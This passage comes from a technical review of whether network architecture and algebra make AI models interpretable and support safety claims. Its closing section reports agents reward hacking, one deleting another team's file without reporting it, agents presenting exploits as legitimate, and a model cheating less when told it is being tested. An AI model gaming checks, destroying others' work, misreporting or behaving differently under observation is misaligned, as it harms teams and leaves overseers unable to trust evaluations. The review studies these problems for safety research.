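Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had described the whole computation. In their account, the network stores a set of points that the representation's matrices permute. These points can be the corners of a tetrahedron for shuffles of four cards, or five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for shuffles of five. Each neuron uses one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also constant on cosets, because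 shuffles that move a given point to the same position affect the neuron in the same way.

This account also explains a long-standing puzzle about why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional irreducible representations of S₅ much more often than the other. A full circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of points. The more common representation can work with five points, and so with 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

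To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs, using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a minimum percentage of questions that the network answers correctly. This minimum must hold even if the explanation is wrong. Running the network on all 14,400 questions gives the exact percentage, but a good explanation should make the proof quicker. For the explanation based on points, the program works as follows.

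1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the questions for which some of the lead is certain to remain.

If the correct answer leads by 10 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 6, it must answer correctly. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 12, it may still answer correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

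Wu and colleagues applied the programs to 100 networks trained on S₅. The program that checked every question proved an average accuracy of 100 per cent in 2.20 seconds. The one based on their own explanation proved an average of 50.4 per cent in 0.75 seconds, with close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The one based on the coset explanation proved nothing for any network. The representation account could not be used to prove a useful bound either, because it did not explain how ReLU carries out the multiplication.

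A bound of zero does not refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for cosets may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions wherever the explanation gave no details. A high bound is much stronger evidence than a bound of zero, and also stronger than the interventions by Stander and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

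All 100 networks had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so the labels on the neurons were correct in every network. But in many of the networks where the proof failed, the neurons did not combine as the explanation required. Some networks, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The labels were therefore not enough to reconstruct the computation, a problem that Gauderis and colleagues' faithfulness condition is meant to expose.

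*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together, but they remain hard to extend to larger networks. According to *Compact Proofs*, the main obstacle is small deviations with no pattern, which an explanation does not cover and which add up from one step to the next.

### How much of the reading the algebra can do in advance

The networks in these experiments also learned a symmetry that nobody had built in. Where the account of Wu and colleagues holds, the score for a candidate answer z to the question xy depends, to a good approximation, only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For the correct answer, this always equals e, the shuffle that does nothing. An idealised network with this property either answers every question correctly or fails in the same way on all of them, so testing it on one question is enough.

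If a designer built this symmetry into the network, one run could replace 14,400, and nobody would have to interpret the neurons. But tying the weights this way requires the group's multiplication table, which the network was supposed to learn. The approach saves the most work when people already know the answer. For most tasks, a designer knows only part of the structure, and researchers still have to work out the rest from the weights.

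Theory can now predict some of what a trained network learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The proof covers a two-layer network that uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation and trains on the complete multiplication table. For groups in which order does not matter, such as hours on a clock, the paper also explains how the neurons together produce the right answer by a kind of majority vote. The random starting weights determine which representation each neuron keeps. For modular addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies earlier interpretations using approximate cosets, which is consistent with the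 coset circuits found for shuffles.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) moves from groups to operations without inverses, as the categorical programme does. It studies a transformer that multiplies remainders. Modulo 6, 2 has no inverse, because no multiple of 2 leaves remainder 1. But 2 and 4 form a small group of their own, in which multiplying by 4 changes nothing and 2 is its own inverse, since 4 × 4 leaves 4, 4 × 2 leaves 2, and 2 × 2 leaves 4. The transformer's computation appears to divide into pieces like this one, with a representation-style mechanism inside each. This accounts for a substantial fraction, though not all, of what the model learned.

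In all these cases researchers recognised a mathematical object they already knew. Sometimes reading a network can also lead to results that researchers can then prove. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studied an infinite group that has a known algorithm, and the model's solution suggested two results that do not follow immediately from that algorithm. The researchers then proved both without the model's help.

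### Families of similar features

Images have no multiplication table, but symmetry still reduces the number of neurons that must be interpreted separately. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that many neurons in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. One family detects curves in ten orientations, and rotating an image that activates one member activates the others in turn. In other families, the members detect the same feature at different sizes or in different colours. There are also mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right.

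The weights between these neurons follow the same pattern. Two families of ten neurons have 100 connections between them. If the weight of each connection depends only on the angle between the two neurons' orientations, a person has to understand ten weights instead of 100. Convolution reduces the number of distinct weights for the same reason, but here the reduction came from training.

A family of related neurons saves researchers less work when the network learned it than when it was built in. Researchers have to search through neurons to find a learned family, and some families have a member missing or wired slightly differently. Someone who studies one curve detector and assumes that the other nine match could overlook the exception. Exact weight tying removes this risk. Convolutional networks already tie weights across positions, so they have one neuron for a feature where an unconstrained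 network might have tens of thousands of shifted copies. Olah and colleagues say this reduction helped make it plausible to understand InceptionV1 at all, and they hope that building in more symmetries could make the early layers about ten times simpler to study.

Symmetry shows that ten neurons detect the same feature at different angles, but a researcher still has to work out that the feature is a curve. Symmetry also reduces the work mainly in the early layers, because rotated copies become less common deeper in the network, where features such as dog heads appear.

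*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) automates part of the search. It trains a dictionary of features on transformed versions of the same images, and sorts features from one layer of InceptionV1 into families by how they respond to each transformation.

### Symmetry-aware sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often the wrong unit to interpret, because networks store more features than they have neurons. Researchers commonly separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

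Rotation causes trouble for sparse autoencoders. If a network responds differently to a square in each of four orientations, the autoencoder's dictionary may need four entries for "square". A small dictionary mixes them with other features, and a large one fills up with near-duplicates. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train the autoencoder to use the same entries for every orientation, and separately fit a matrix M that predicts how a quarter turn of the image changes the activations. Two quarter turns then correspond to applying M twice.

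On artificial images of simple shapes, M explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the rotated activations for three kinds of network. It explained about 94 per cent for a network trained on galaxies and 88 per cent for one trained on blood cells. Erdogan and Lucic also tested whether a simple classifier could use the dictionary entries to identify shapes, four types of galaxy, and 18 types of blood cell. The symmetry-aware autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers in all three settings.

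They did this on galaxies and blood cells even though they generally reproduced the original activations less accurately than ordinary autoencoders. An artificial example with known features suggests why. When many features share a few dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder can reduce its error by learning directions that match no real feature. Reproducing the activations well is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the real features.

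These results support building known symmetries into the tools of interpretation. They are weaker evidence for building symmetries into the network under study, because the networks in the experiments were not rotation-equivariant by construction. In an equivariant architecture the designer already has an exact formula for M, which avoids both learning it and errors like the 12 per cent that the learned M missed on blood cells. The experiments also measure success indirectly, by whether features help a classifier. Such features are not necessarily ones that a person understands, and classifiers that use the raw activations often do better still.

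### Symmetries that make a reading meaningless

Symmetry can also show that an apparent finding is an artifact of the chosen coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. Any property that such a change alters cannot be a property of the function.

Attention is a simple case, because it uses queries and keys only through their dot products. With the key (2, 3), the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) give scores of 5 and −1. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key changes the queries to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the key to (1, 3), but leaves both scores unchanged. The two queries were at right angles before the change and are not afterwards, so a researcher who concluded from the right angle that they represent unrelated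 concepts would be relying on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The change does not affect the network's main stream of activations between layers, so it does not rule out claims about angles there.

The coefficients of an equivariant layer have the same problem when they depend on a solver's arbitrary choice of basis. The algebra identifies the arbitrary choices in advance, so an analyst can restrict the explanation to quantities that do not depend on them.

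### No controlled comparison so far

The direct test of whether built-in algebra makes networks easier to understand would be to train two networks to the same accuracy on the same task, one with the structure and one without, and measure how much work it takes to explain each. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

The closest experiment is by Olah and colleagues, who trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. It learned its own versions of the curve, boundary and fur detectors they had found in InceptionV1. They had predicted this, which supports their reading of InceptionV1. But they did not tune the new network, its accuracy was very poor, and they did not measure whether it was easier to interpret.

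Some researchers suspect that equivariance makes networks harder to interpret. *Latent space design of interatomic potentials* (2026) says that growing model size and imposed equivariance have together moved the internal representations of atomic models further from interpretable physics and chemistry. The paper does not separate the two causes, and a model with millions of weights would be hard to interpret even without equivariance. The concern is still reasonable, because the directional features that make these models accurate are more abstract than the distances and angles in older ones.

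Work on sparsity shows that such a comparison is feasible. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero and compared them with ordinary models of similar loss. For a set of simple tasks, it searched each model for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A constraint on the weights can therefore make a network measurably easier to interpret, but this constraint was chosen to reduce the number of connections and was not based on the algebra of the task.

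## Designing networks whose parts have a stated meaning

Sparse weights leave fewer connections to explain, but someone still has to work out after training what each part stands for. A designer can try to decide this before training by choosing a layout whose wires and boxes match things people already have names for. The trained parts may still not behave as their names suggest, so their behavior needs to be tested against those names.

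### Structure, semantics and interpretation

Tull and colleagues use a functor to assign data to a diagram's wires and functions to its boxes. A separate interpretation assigns human concepts to some of the wires, boxes and values.

One of their examples is a model that predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season determines the sprinkler setting and the rainfall, which together determine how wet the ground is, and wetness determines slipperiness. The functor maps the sprinkler wire to the set {0, 1}. An abstract interpretation adds that this wire stands for the sprinkler, and a concrete one adds that 1 means "on". A value's meaning depends on its wire, since 0.5 might be a brightness on one wire and a size on another.

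An interpretation can leave parts unlabelled, such as a transformer's queries, keys and values. If researchers later find out what one of them stands for, they can add it to the interpretation without changing the diagram. The same diagram can be interpretable in one use and not in another. For example, the parts of a linear model have names when it is applied to age and income, but not when it is applied to unnamed features.

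Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has an interpretation. The class includes the linear models and rule lists that Rudin recommends, and causal models such as the one for slippery ground. The definition sets no limit on size. Even a list of a million rules qualifies, because software can help a person trace any one decision through it. The definition therefore guarantees a known meaning for each part, but not an account of the whole model that a person could check.

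### Arguing from a diagram

Labelled parts support three kinds of explanation. An example is the text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", followed by the question "Is Bob employed?" The diagram has one wire for each person. A box labelled "hired" joins Alice's and Bob's wires, and a later box labelled "spoke to" joins Alice's and Claire's.

We can show that an input has no influence on the answer by tracing the wires backwards from the answer. Bob's wire leads back through "hired" to the starting states of Alice and Bob. Claire's wire meets Alice's only after "hired", so nothing about Claire can affect the answer, whatever the weights are. This argument assumes that ignoring all of a box's outputs is the same as never running it, which is true of ordinary functions. The network's construction guarantees this limit on information flow, but the limit can be wrong for a text that does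 not relate events in order, because a later sentence may be relevant to Bob.

In diagram surgery, a tester changes part of the diagram and runs the model again. Replacing "hired" with "fired", for example, should change the answer. Editing the input text would have the same effect here, but the no-influence argument lets the tester leave out Claire's part of the diagram. In models with labelled internal wires, a tester can also set an intermediate value that no input directly controls.

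Rewriting gives a proof. In one example, the text puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, and then has Alice follow Bob. The question is where Alice is. Suppose that two equations hold in the trained model:

- "X follows Y" has the same effect as putting X where Y is.
- Asking where X is, after "X is in Z", returns Z.

The first equation replaces "Alice follows Bob" with "Alice is in the kitchen". The second then returns "the kitchen", and Claire's wire drops out. The same proof explains the answer for any names and rooms.

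A designer can build the equations into the model, reward them during training or look for them afterwards. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown, outside simple models such as rule lists, that a sufficiently rich model can be trained to satisfy them. Equations learned in training would usually hold only approximately, and the errors can grow over a long chain of rewrites.

Ordinary networks do not support such proofs even when their answers look consistent. Suppose a language model describes employed homeowners as reliable and grants loans to reliable applicants. It may still refuse a loan to an employed homeowner, because it can compute each answer in a different way. In a recurrent network, the conclusion that employed homeowners get loans would follow if "employed homeowner" and "reliable" left the network in nearly the same state, because later steps depend on these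 phrases only through the state and their outputs vary smoothly with it.

### Text models wired by grammar

DisCoCirc, a framework for language models developed largely at the company Quantinuum, turns diagrams like these into trainable networks. Grammar determines how the boxes are connected, and *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023) describes software that derives these connections from English text. Each word has its own box, used in every text that contains the word, and training adjusts what the boxes do.

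Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, tested the idea on artificial stories in which people walk north or south, turn around, follow each other or go in opposite directions. The task was to determine whether two of the people end up going the same way. Each person's wire was one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, whose state corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere.

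Duneau and colleagues trained their model on stories with at most eight people. Its accuracy did not fall as stories grew to 20 people in simulation, or to 30 people in a smaller sample that they ran on a quantum processor. They had used stories with 9 to 20 people to choose among versions of the model, so the least biased evidence comes from the 129 stories with 21 to 30 people. GPT-4, small transformers and an older kind of recurrent network did no better than guessing on the larger stories. Duneau and colleagues caution that a fair comparison is difficult, and the result provides little evidence about the language models of 2026.

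The designers also supplied part of the solution by defining "goes in the opposite direction of" as following someone and then turning around, so the model did not have to learn how these words are related during training.

The trained boxes were easy to interpret. North and south sat near opposite poles of the sphere, and "turns around" was a rotation of roughly 180 degrees. Thirty turns should cancel out, but they had about the same effect as one, which implies an error of roughly 6 degrees per turn. After 15 turns in a row, the error reaches about 90 degrees and the model's answer is no better than chance. The box for "follows" usually prevents this because it moves both people's states towards one of the poles, which removes the error. A tester who knows this can write a story that the model gets wrong without having to search for one.

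In a harder version, people could walk in four directions and make quarter turns. Accuracy again held up in simulations with up to 20 people, but the model's parts showed that it had not learned the task. Four directions take two bits to represent, and each person still had a single qubit. The model had merged north with west and south with east, so in effect it tracked only two directions. It scored well because few stories in the data ended with the two people at right angles.

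Duneau and colleagues confirmed this by adding one more sentence to the end of each story. Adding a quarter turn lowered accuracy, and adding a half turn left it about the same. When the added sentence had one of the two people follow the other, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Reading the parts had revealed a failure that did not show in the test scores. This is the best evidence in this line of work that a designed layout can help with safety checks.

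### When a part does not do what its name says

Larger parts are harder to draw than single qubits. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) tried a method that does not depend on drawing them. The task came from bAbI, a set of simple reading tests. In each story, people move between rooms and pick up or drop objects, and the question is whether a certain person is in a certain place.

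Duneau built quantum and neural versions with the same grammatical wiring. On longer stories and on stories with synonyms, both got about 90 to 97 per cent right in training and 70 to 80 per cent on new examples, where guessing would give 50. On new combinations of familiar words, the quantum version did about as well as on the other tests, while the nonlinear neural version did no better than guessing. Wiring a network by grammar therefore does not ensure that it learns rules that generalise to new sentences.

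To find out what the quantum version had learned, Duneau compared short fragments, such as a person moving to the park, by their effect on the answer. The model had grouped most synonyms correctly, and people picking things up had little effect on its answers. But it was poor at distinguishing who had entered a room. It answered something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" Sorting the test stories confirmed this, as the model tended to be wrong when someone else was in the room, most often by answering yes. Longer stories mention the room more often, which explains why accuracy fell with length.

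This model answered the wrong question even though every box in it was correctly named. The wiring could not prevent this, because the question takes the wires for both Andrew and the park as input, and anyone else's visit to the park also passes through the park's wire. The layout did divide the model into fragments that people could understand and test separately, which allowed one researcher to locate the fault.

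The quantum versions also need much more computation as the number of people grows. Simulating n people in the most direct way takes about 2^(2(n+1)) numbers, which is 262,144 for eight people and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for 30. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024) proves that answering questions in this model is as hard as any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. The task itself does not require this much computation, since ordinary programs can easily keep track of 30 people, and a neural version of the model avoids the problem. Tull and colleagues note that quantum states also make labelling harder, because the joint state of two entangled qubits does not split into one state for each person.

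### Interpretability relative to a user

A person can know the name of every part and still be unable to predict what the model will do. Barbiero and colleagues start their definition of interpretability from prediction. Their main condition is a commuting square like the one for equivariance, with the user's mental model along the bottom. One route runs the network and translates its answer into the user's terms. The other translates the input first and has the user predict the answer. Both routes must give the same answer for every input.

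Checking this directly is hopeless for all but tiny inputs, since a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. The remaining three conditions are meant to make the check manageable and meaningful:

- **Information invariance.** The network first compresses the input and keeps everything relevant to the answer. If ten yes-or-no features are enough, the table has 1,024 rows.
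- **Concept-closure invariance.** The translation preserves meaning. Replacing "black" with "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects.
- **Structural invariance.** The network's rule belongs to a family that this user can reason about.

The last condition makes interpretability depend on who is examining the network. For a network that computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only about weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with a positive total meaning yes. No such sum computes exclusive or. It would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive and b to be negative. Adding the first two shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2b is positive, and since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, so the student would wrongly answer yes for two 1s. A researcher who can also reason about max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can express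 exclusive or exactly, as x₁ + x₂ minus twice that term, so the network is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

This definition is stricter than that of Tull and colleagues. The list of a million rules fails it unless the user can predict what the list will do. A decision tree over individual pixels fails because pixels are not concepts. Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then answer from those alone, meet the condition on meaning. But they fail the definition if an unconstrained network turns the concepts into the answer. If a linear rule is used instead, they are often weak classifiers.

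Barbiero and colleagues explicitly include the user in their definition, which is their reply to the view that interpretability depends too much on people and tasks to be defined mathematically. But the definition takes the user's family of mental models as given, and measuring what a doctor or a judge can reason about may be as hard as interpreting the network. The paper has no experiments, so it does not show that a capable network can meet all four conditions for any real user.

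### Sparse weights

Other designers constrain the network so that its parts are easier to name after training, instead of naming them in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, and only a quarter of the activations could be nonzero.

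One of the 20 test tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the type from the second. The network can still perform the task when everything outside such a circuit is removed, but not when the circuit itself is removed.

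Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and applies a threshold. This suggests that it will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. With a threshold of 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but in 20 tokens the average falls to 0.1, which wrongly indicates a flat one. The researchers found that the full model does fail on long lists in this way, as do ordinary models of similar ability. As with the story about repeated turns, correctly predicting a new failure supports an explanation much more strongly than fitting known answers does.

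Reading each of three circuits this way took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Some neurons had the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not. One weight can also take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so the follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tries to explain weights one at a time, without starting from a task.

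At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. As an alternative, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two at every layer. The sparse model would then explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another also applies again here.

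### Products and programs

Bilinear layers simplify a network's algebra without removing any weights, by replacing functions such as ReLU with products of two weighted sums. Suppose one hidden unit computes (x₁ + x₂)², another computes (x₁ − x₂)², and the output is the first minus the second. The output simplifies to 4x₁x₂, so the layer multiplies its inputs, even though each unit squares a sum or a difference. A ReLU layer has no single formula of this kind because its formula changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

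A table of coefficients, one for each pair of inputs, thus fully describes a bilinear layer. For an image of 784 pixels, each output has 307,720 coefficients. Standard algebra can rewrite the table as a weighted sum of squared patterns, and if a few patterns dominate, a person can look at them as pictures. If none do, the formula is exact but unreadable. Each added layer doubles the degree of the formula, which makes it harder to read. Two layers give products of four pixels, with about 16 billion possible coefficients per output. Keeping the formula factored into smaller linked tables, as a tensor network, avoids storing all of these coefficients but does not give the factors a meaning.

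A designer can also force a transformer to behave like a program. Every internal variable takes one of a few values, each attention head copies from exactly one position, and all the remaining steps are lookup tables. After training, software can print the network as code. The circuit for quotation marks would become two lines, one that finds the opening mark and one that copies its type. The tables stay short only if each step uses few variables. With ten values per variable, a step that reads two variables needs 100 rows, and one that reads five needs 100,000. These constraints also make training harder, for the same reason as with the rounded carry in addition. The printed variables have no names until a person works out what they represent.

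A compiler can instead turn a human-written program into a transformer's weights. Every part then has a known meaning, but the network has learned nothing the programmer didn't already know.

### Which ingredient did the work

Sparsity has the best evidence, because the OpenAI team compared sparse and ordinary models at similar loss and measured the difference. The models' layout was close to that of GPT-2, an ordinary language model, and was not based on category theory.

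No comparable experiment isolates the effect of algebraic layout. In the text models, researchers used the layout to choose which fragments to test, and it guaranteed that some information could not reach an answer. But the clearest interpretations came from the stories about walking, where the designers had also built in relations between words and used parts small enough to draw. Duneau and colleagues expect that later models will generally lack such built-in relations. Training models that share the same grammatical wiring, with and without those relations, would show how much of the clarity came from the wiring.

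Discreteness also helped keep the model of two directions reliable, because "follows" kept pushing states towards one of two poles, much as rounding keeps a carry at 0 or 1. The same push hid the quarter turns in the model of four directions, which had too few states for its task.

All of these networks needed human labels. Researchers labelled the sparse circuits after training and then tested the labels. The text models had labels from the start, but these needed testing just as much, as the model that confused Andrew with somebody shows.

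## Deciding what safety claim the construction supports

A network can have correctly named parts and still solve the wrong problem, so a reviewer deciding whether to approve it does better to start from the harm it could cause than from its architecture.

### A reviewer's procedure

1. State the unwanted behaviour in plain words, including whom it would hurt and where the network will run.
2. Write it as a property, a condition that is either true or false of the system.
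3. Ask whether the architecture forces the property for every setting of the weights. The quickest check is to look for a counterexample, a function that satisfies the constraint and still does the harm.
4. List what other evidence the case needs, about the running program, the trained weights, the inputs and the setting.
5. Write down the claim that the guarantee and the evidence support together, and nothing broader.

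Whether an architecture can guarantee the property produced by the second step depends on the kind of property. Some properties concern one input at a time, such as "never recommend more than 50 milligrams". A designer can guarantee this one by making the output 50·σ(z), which stays between 0 and 50 whatever the weights are. An architecture can also guarantee invariance, which compares the outputs for two inputs. But equal approval rates for two groups depend on who applies, and "the room never overheats" depends on the room, so knowing the network's layers is not enough to establish either.

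Counterexamples are usually easy to find in the third step, because universal approximation means that a large enough network can come close to almost any function the constraint allows.

### A lender that ignores the protected attribute

Gavranović and colleagues give fairness as their example of a guarantee that matters to society. Suppose a lender wants to avoid treating people worse because of their group. A model f is invariant to the group if f(x, a) = f(x, b), where x is the rest of the application and a and b are any two groups. The designer can easily guarantee this by leaving the group out of the input.

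Suppose 90 of 100 people in group A live in a favoured postcode, and 10 of 100 people in group B do. A network that approves everyone in that postcode and nobody else doesn't use group membership, but it approves 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B.

The network can represent the group internally without receiving it as an input. A hidden unit that records the postcode also predicts the group, because guessing A for the favoured postcode and B for the other is right for 180 of the 200 people.

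The reviewer could ask for equal approval rates instead. If the network approves a share p of applicants from the favoured postcode and a share q of the others, the rates are 0.9p + 0.1q for group A and 0.1p + 0.9q for group B. They differ by 0.8(p − q). With the postcode as its only input, the network can equalise the rates only by treating both postcodes alike, which means ignoring its input. More inputs would allow other solutions, but these depend on how the inputs vary between the groups. If people moved until the split was 60 and 40, the network with the same weights would approve 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a result that no theorem about the architecture alone could have ruled out.

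Invariance can also prevent a network from correcting a biased score. Suppose an employer's aptitude test understates the ability of people in group B by 10 points, and the pass mark is 60. Someone in group A with an ability of 65 passes, while someone in group B with the same ability scores 55 and fails. To correct the score, a network has to use the person's group.

The architecture supports the claim that changing only an applicant's recorded group never changes the decision. A claim of fairness requires approval and error rates for each group among real applicants, so somebody has to record the attribute the network ignores. Somebody also has to decide which differences in those rates are unacceptable, which isn't a mathematical question.

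### Networks built from the laws of logic

Nye's logical networks are meant to support a stronger safety claim. Suppose a hospital wants a system that never prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. This property can be written as a formula that allows the system to prescribe penicillin only if "infection and not allergic" is true.

Nye's three-stage construction starts from a Lawvere theory, a category that records the operations and laws of one kind of algebra. Its objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an arrow from n to 1 is an operation with n inputs. AND and OR are arrows from 2 to 1, and NOT is an arrow from 1 to 1. Each law equates two composite arrows. For example, De Morgan's law equates "not (x and y)" with "(not x) or (not y)".

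1. Form every expression that the operations allow, and treat two expressions as the same arrow if the laws make them equal.
2. Map the theory into Para by giving each operation a smooth function with weights. Each law then becomes an equation between weights.
3. Wire the layers to follow a formula. For "A and (B or C)", an OR layer feeds an AND layer. All AND layers in the network share one set of weights, and so do all OR layers.

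This works for logics with finitely many operations and axioms, including propositional logic and several logics of possibility and time. It does not cover full first-order logic, which can make statements about every member of an infinite collection.

Nye's paper contains no experiments. It reports no task accuracy, training time or comparison with an ordinary network, so a reviewer can assess only the mathematics. Small cases show some limits. At β = 10, where β sets how sharply the gates switch, AND gives exactly the same output when its inputs swap places, but De Morgan's law holds only approximately. For x = y = 1, "not (x and y)" comes to 0.00005 and "(not x) or (not y)" comes to 0.0067.

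No finite β makes every law hold exactly, so training has to allow a tolerance, as Nye's algorithm does when it checks the constraints after each step.

Nye's bound on the error of a gate also assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose an image classifier assigns 0.6 to a statement x. By the laws of logic, "x and x" should equal x, but the smooth AND gives 0.05.

A reviewer has to assess the laws, the formula and the inputs separately. The laws are hard-wired, up to the tolerance, but they exclude very little, because AND, OR and NOT can express every yes-or-no rule. With ten yes-or-no inputs, all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules remain. Nye proves that these networks can express only functions built from the chosen operations, and expects this to keep out "spurious, logically-invalid correlations". But a spurious correlation can be expressed as a valid formula, such as the one-variable rule "approve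 if the postcode is favoured".

The formula therefore matters more than the laws. If people write the formula, they can read it, and training adjusts little beyond how sharply each gate switches. If the formula is learned in training, the laws do not narrow which formula is learned. In either case, the network is fast because it evaluates a formula for given truth values rather than searching for conclusions that follow from a set of premises.

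Even if every gate works correctly, the network can still make an unsafe recommendation when its inputs are wrong. For example, if a clerk has merged two patients' records, the network might receive 0 for "allergic" when the true value is 1, and recommend penicillin. Connecting logical symbols to images, text and other raw data is called symbol grounding, and Nye leaves it to future research.

If the designers write the formula and the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the construction supports the claim that the network evaluates that formula to within a stated error. The hospital still needs evidence that the formula is medically sound and that the records are accurate.

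### An agent that must not cheat

An AI agent works through tasks on a computer with little supervision. It cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes the checks on its work without doing the work as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

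Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of tasks, an agent that cheated independently in each task would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. For this case, the reviewer can write the property that the agent never deletes a file another team is using, and an ordinary permission system can enforce it. But the test also counts tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and no list of forbidden actions covers those in general.

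A general property would have to be something like "whenever the checker accepts a run, the task is really done." Proving it requires a definition of "really done" that is precise enough for a machine to evaluate. Anyone who had that definition would use it as the checker, and then no run could pass without doing the task. For most tasks nobody has such a definition, so there is no algebraic structure from which to derive an architecture.

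A trained agent's own account of its work does not reliably show whether it cheated. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 72 per cent of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes cheat even when their own reasoning mentions the instructions against it.

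A March 2024 pitch posted by the CyberCat Institute comes closest to an architectural proposal. It described networks with "invariant preferences", which would try to bring about or avoid certain states of the world no matter what they learned. It suggested using coalgebras to state these preferences, because the preferences concern what a network does rather than what it receives. The project had no funding at the time. The main obstacle, which the post acknowledged, is that an agent acts on its own model of the world, so the guarantee would be only as good as that model. For example, an agent required to avoid destroying other people's work could still delete a file if it wrongly believed the file was unused.

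The remaining option is testing, but a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt agents to cheat and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

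Deleting that line from every prompt would make the agent exactly invariant to it, but this symmetry may not fix the problem. A model can often infer from other details that it is in a test, just as the lender's network can infer the group from the postcode.

For now, the architecture of these agents supports no claim about cheating. A developer can instead report how often an agent cheats on named tests and how closely those tests resemble its real work.

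### Specifying the system around the AI

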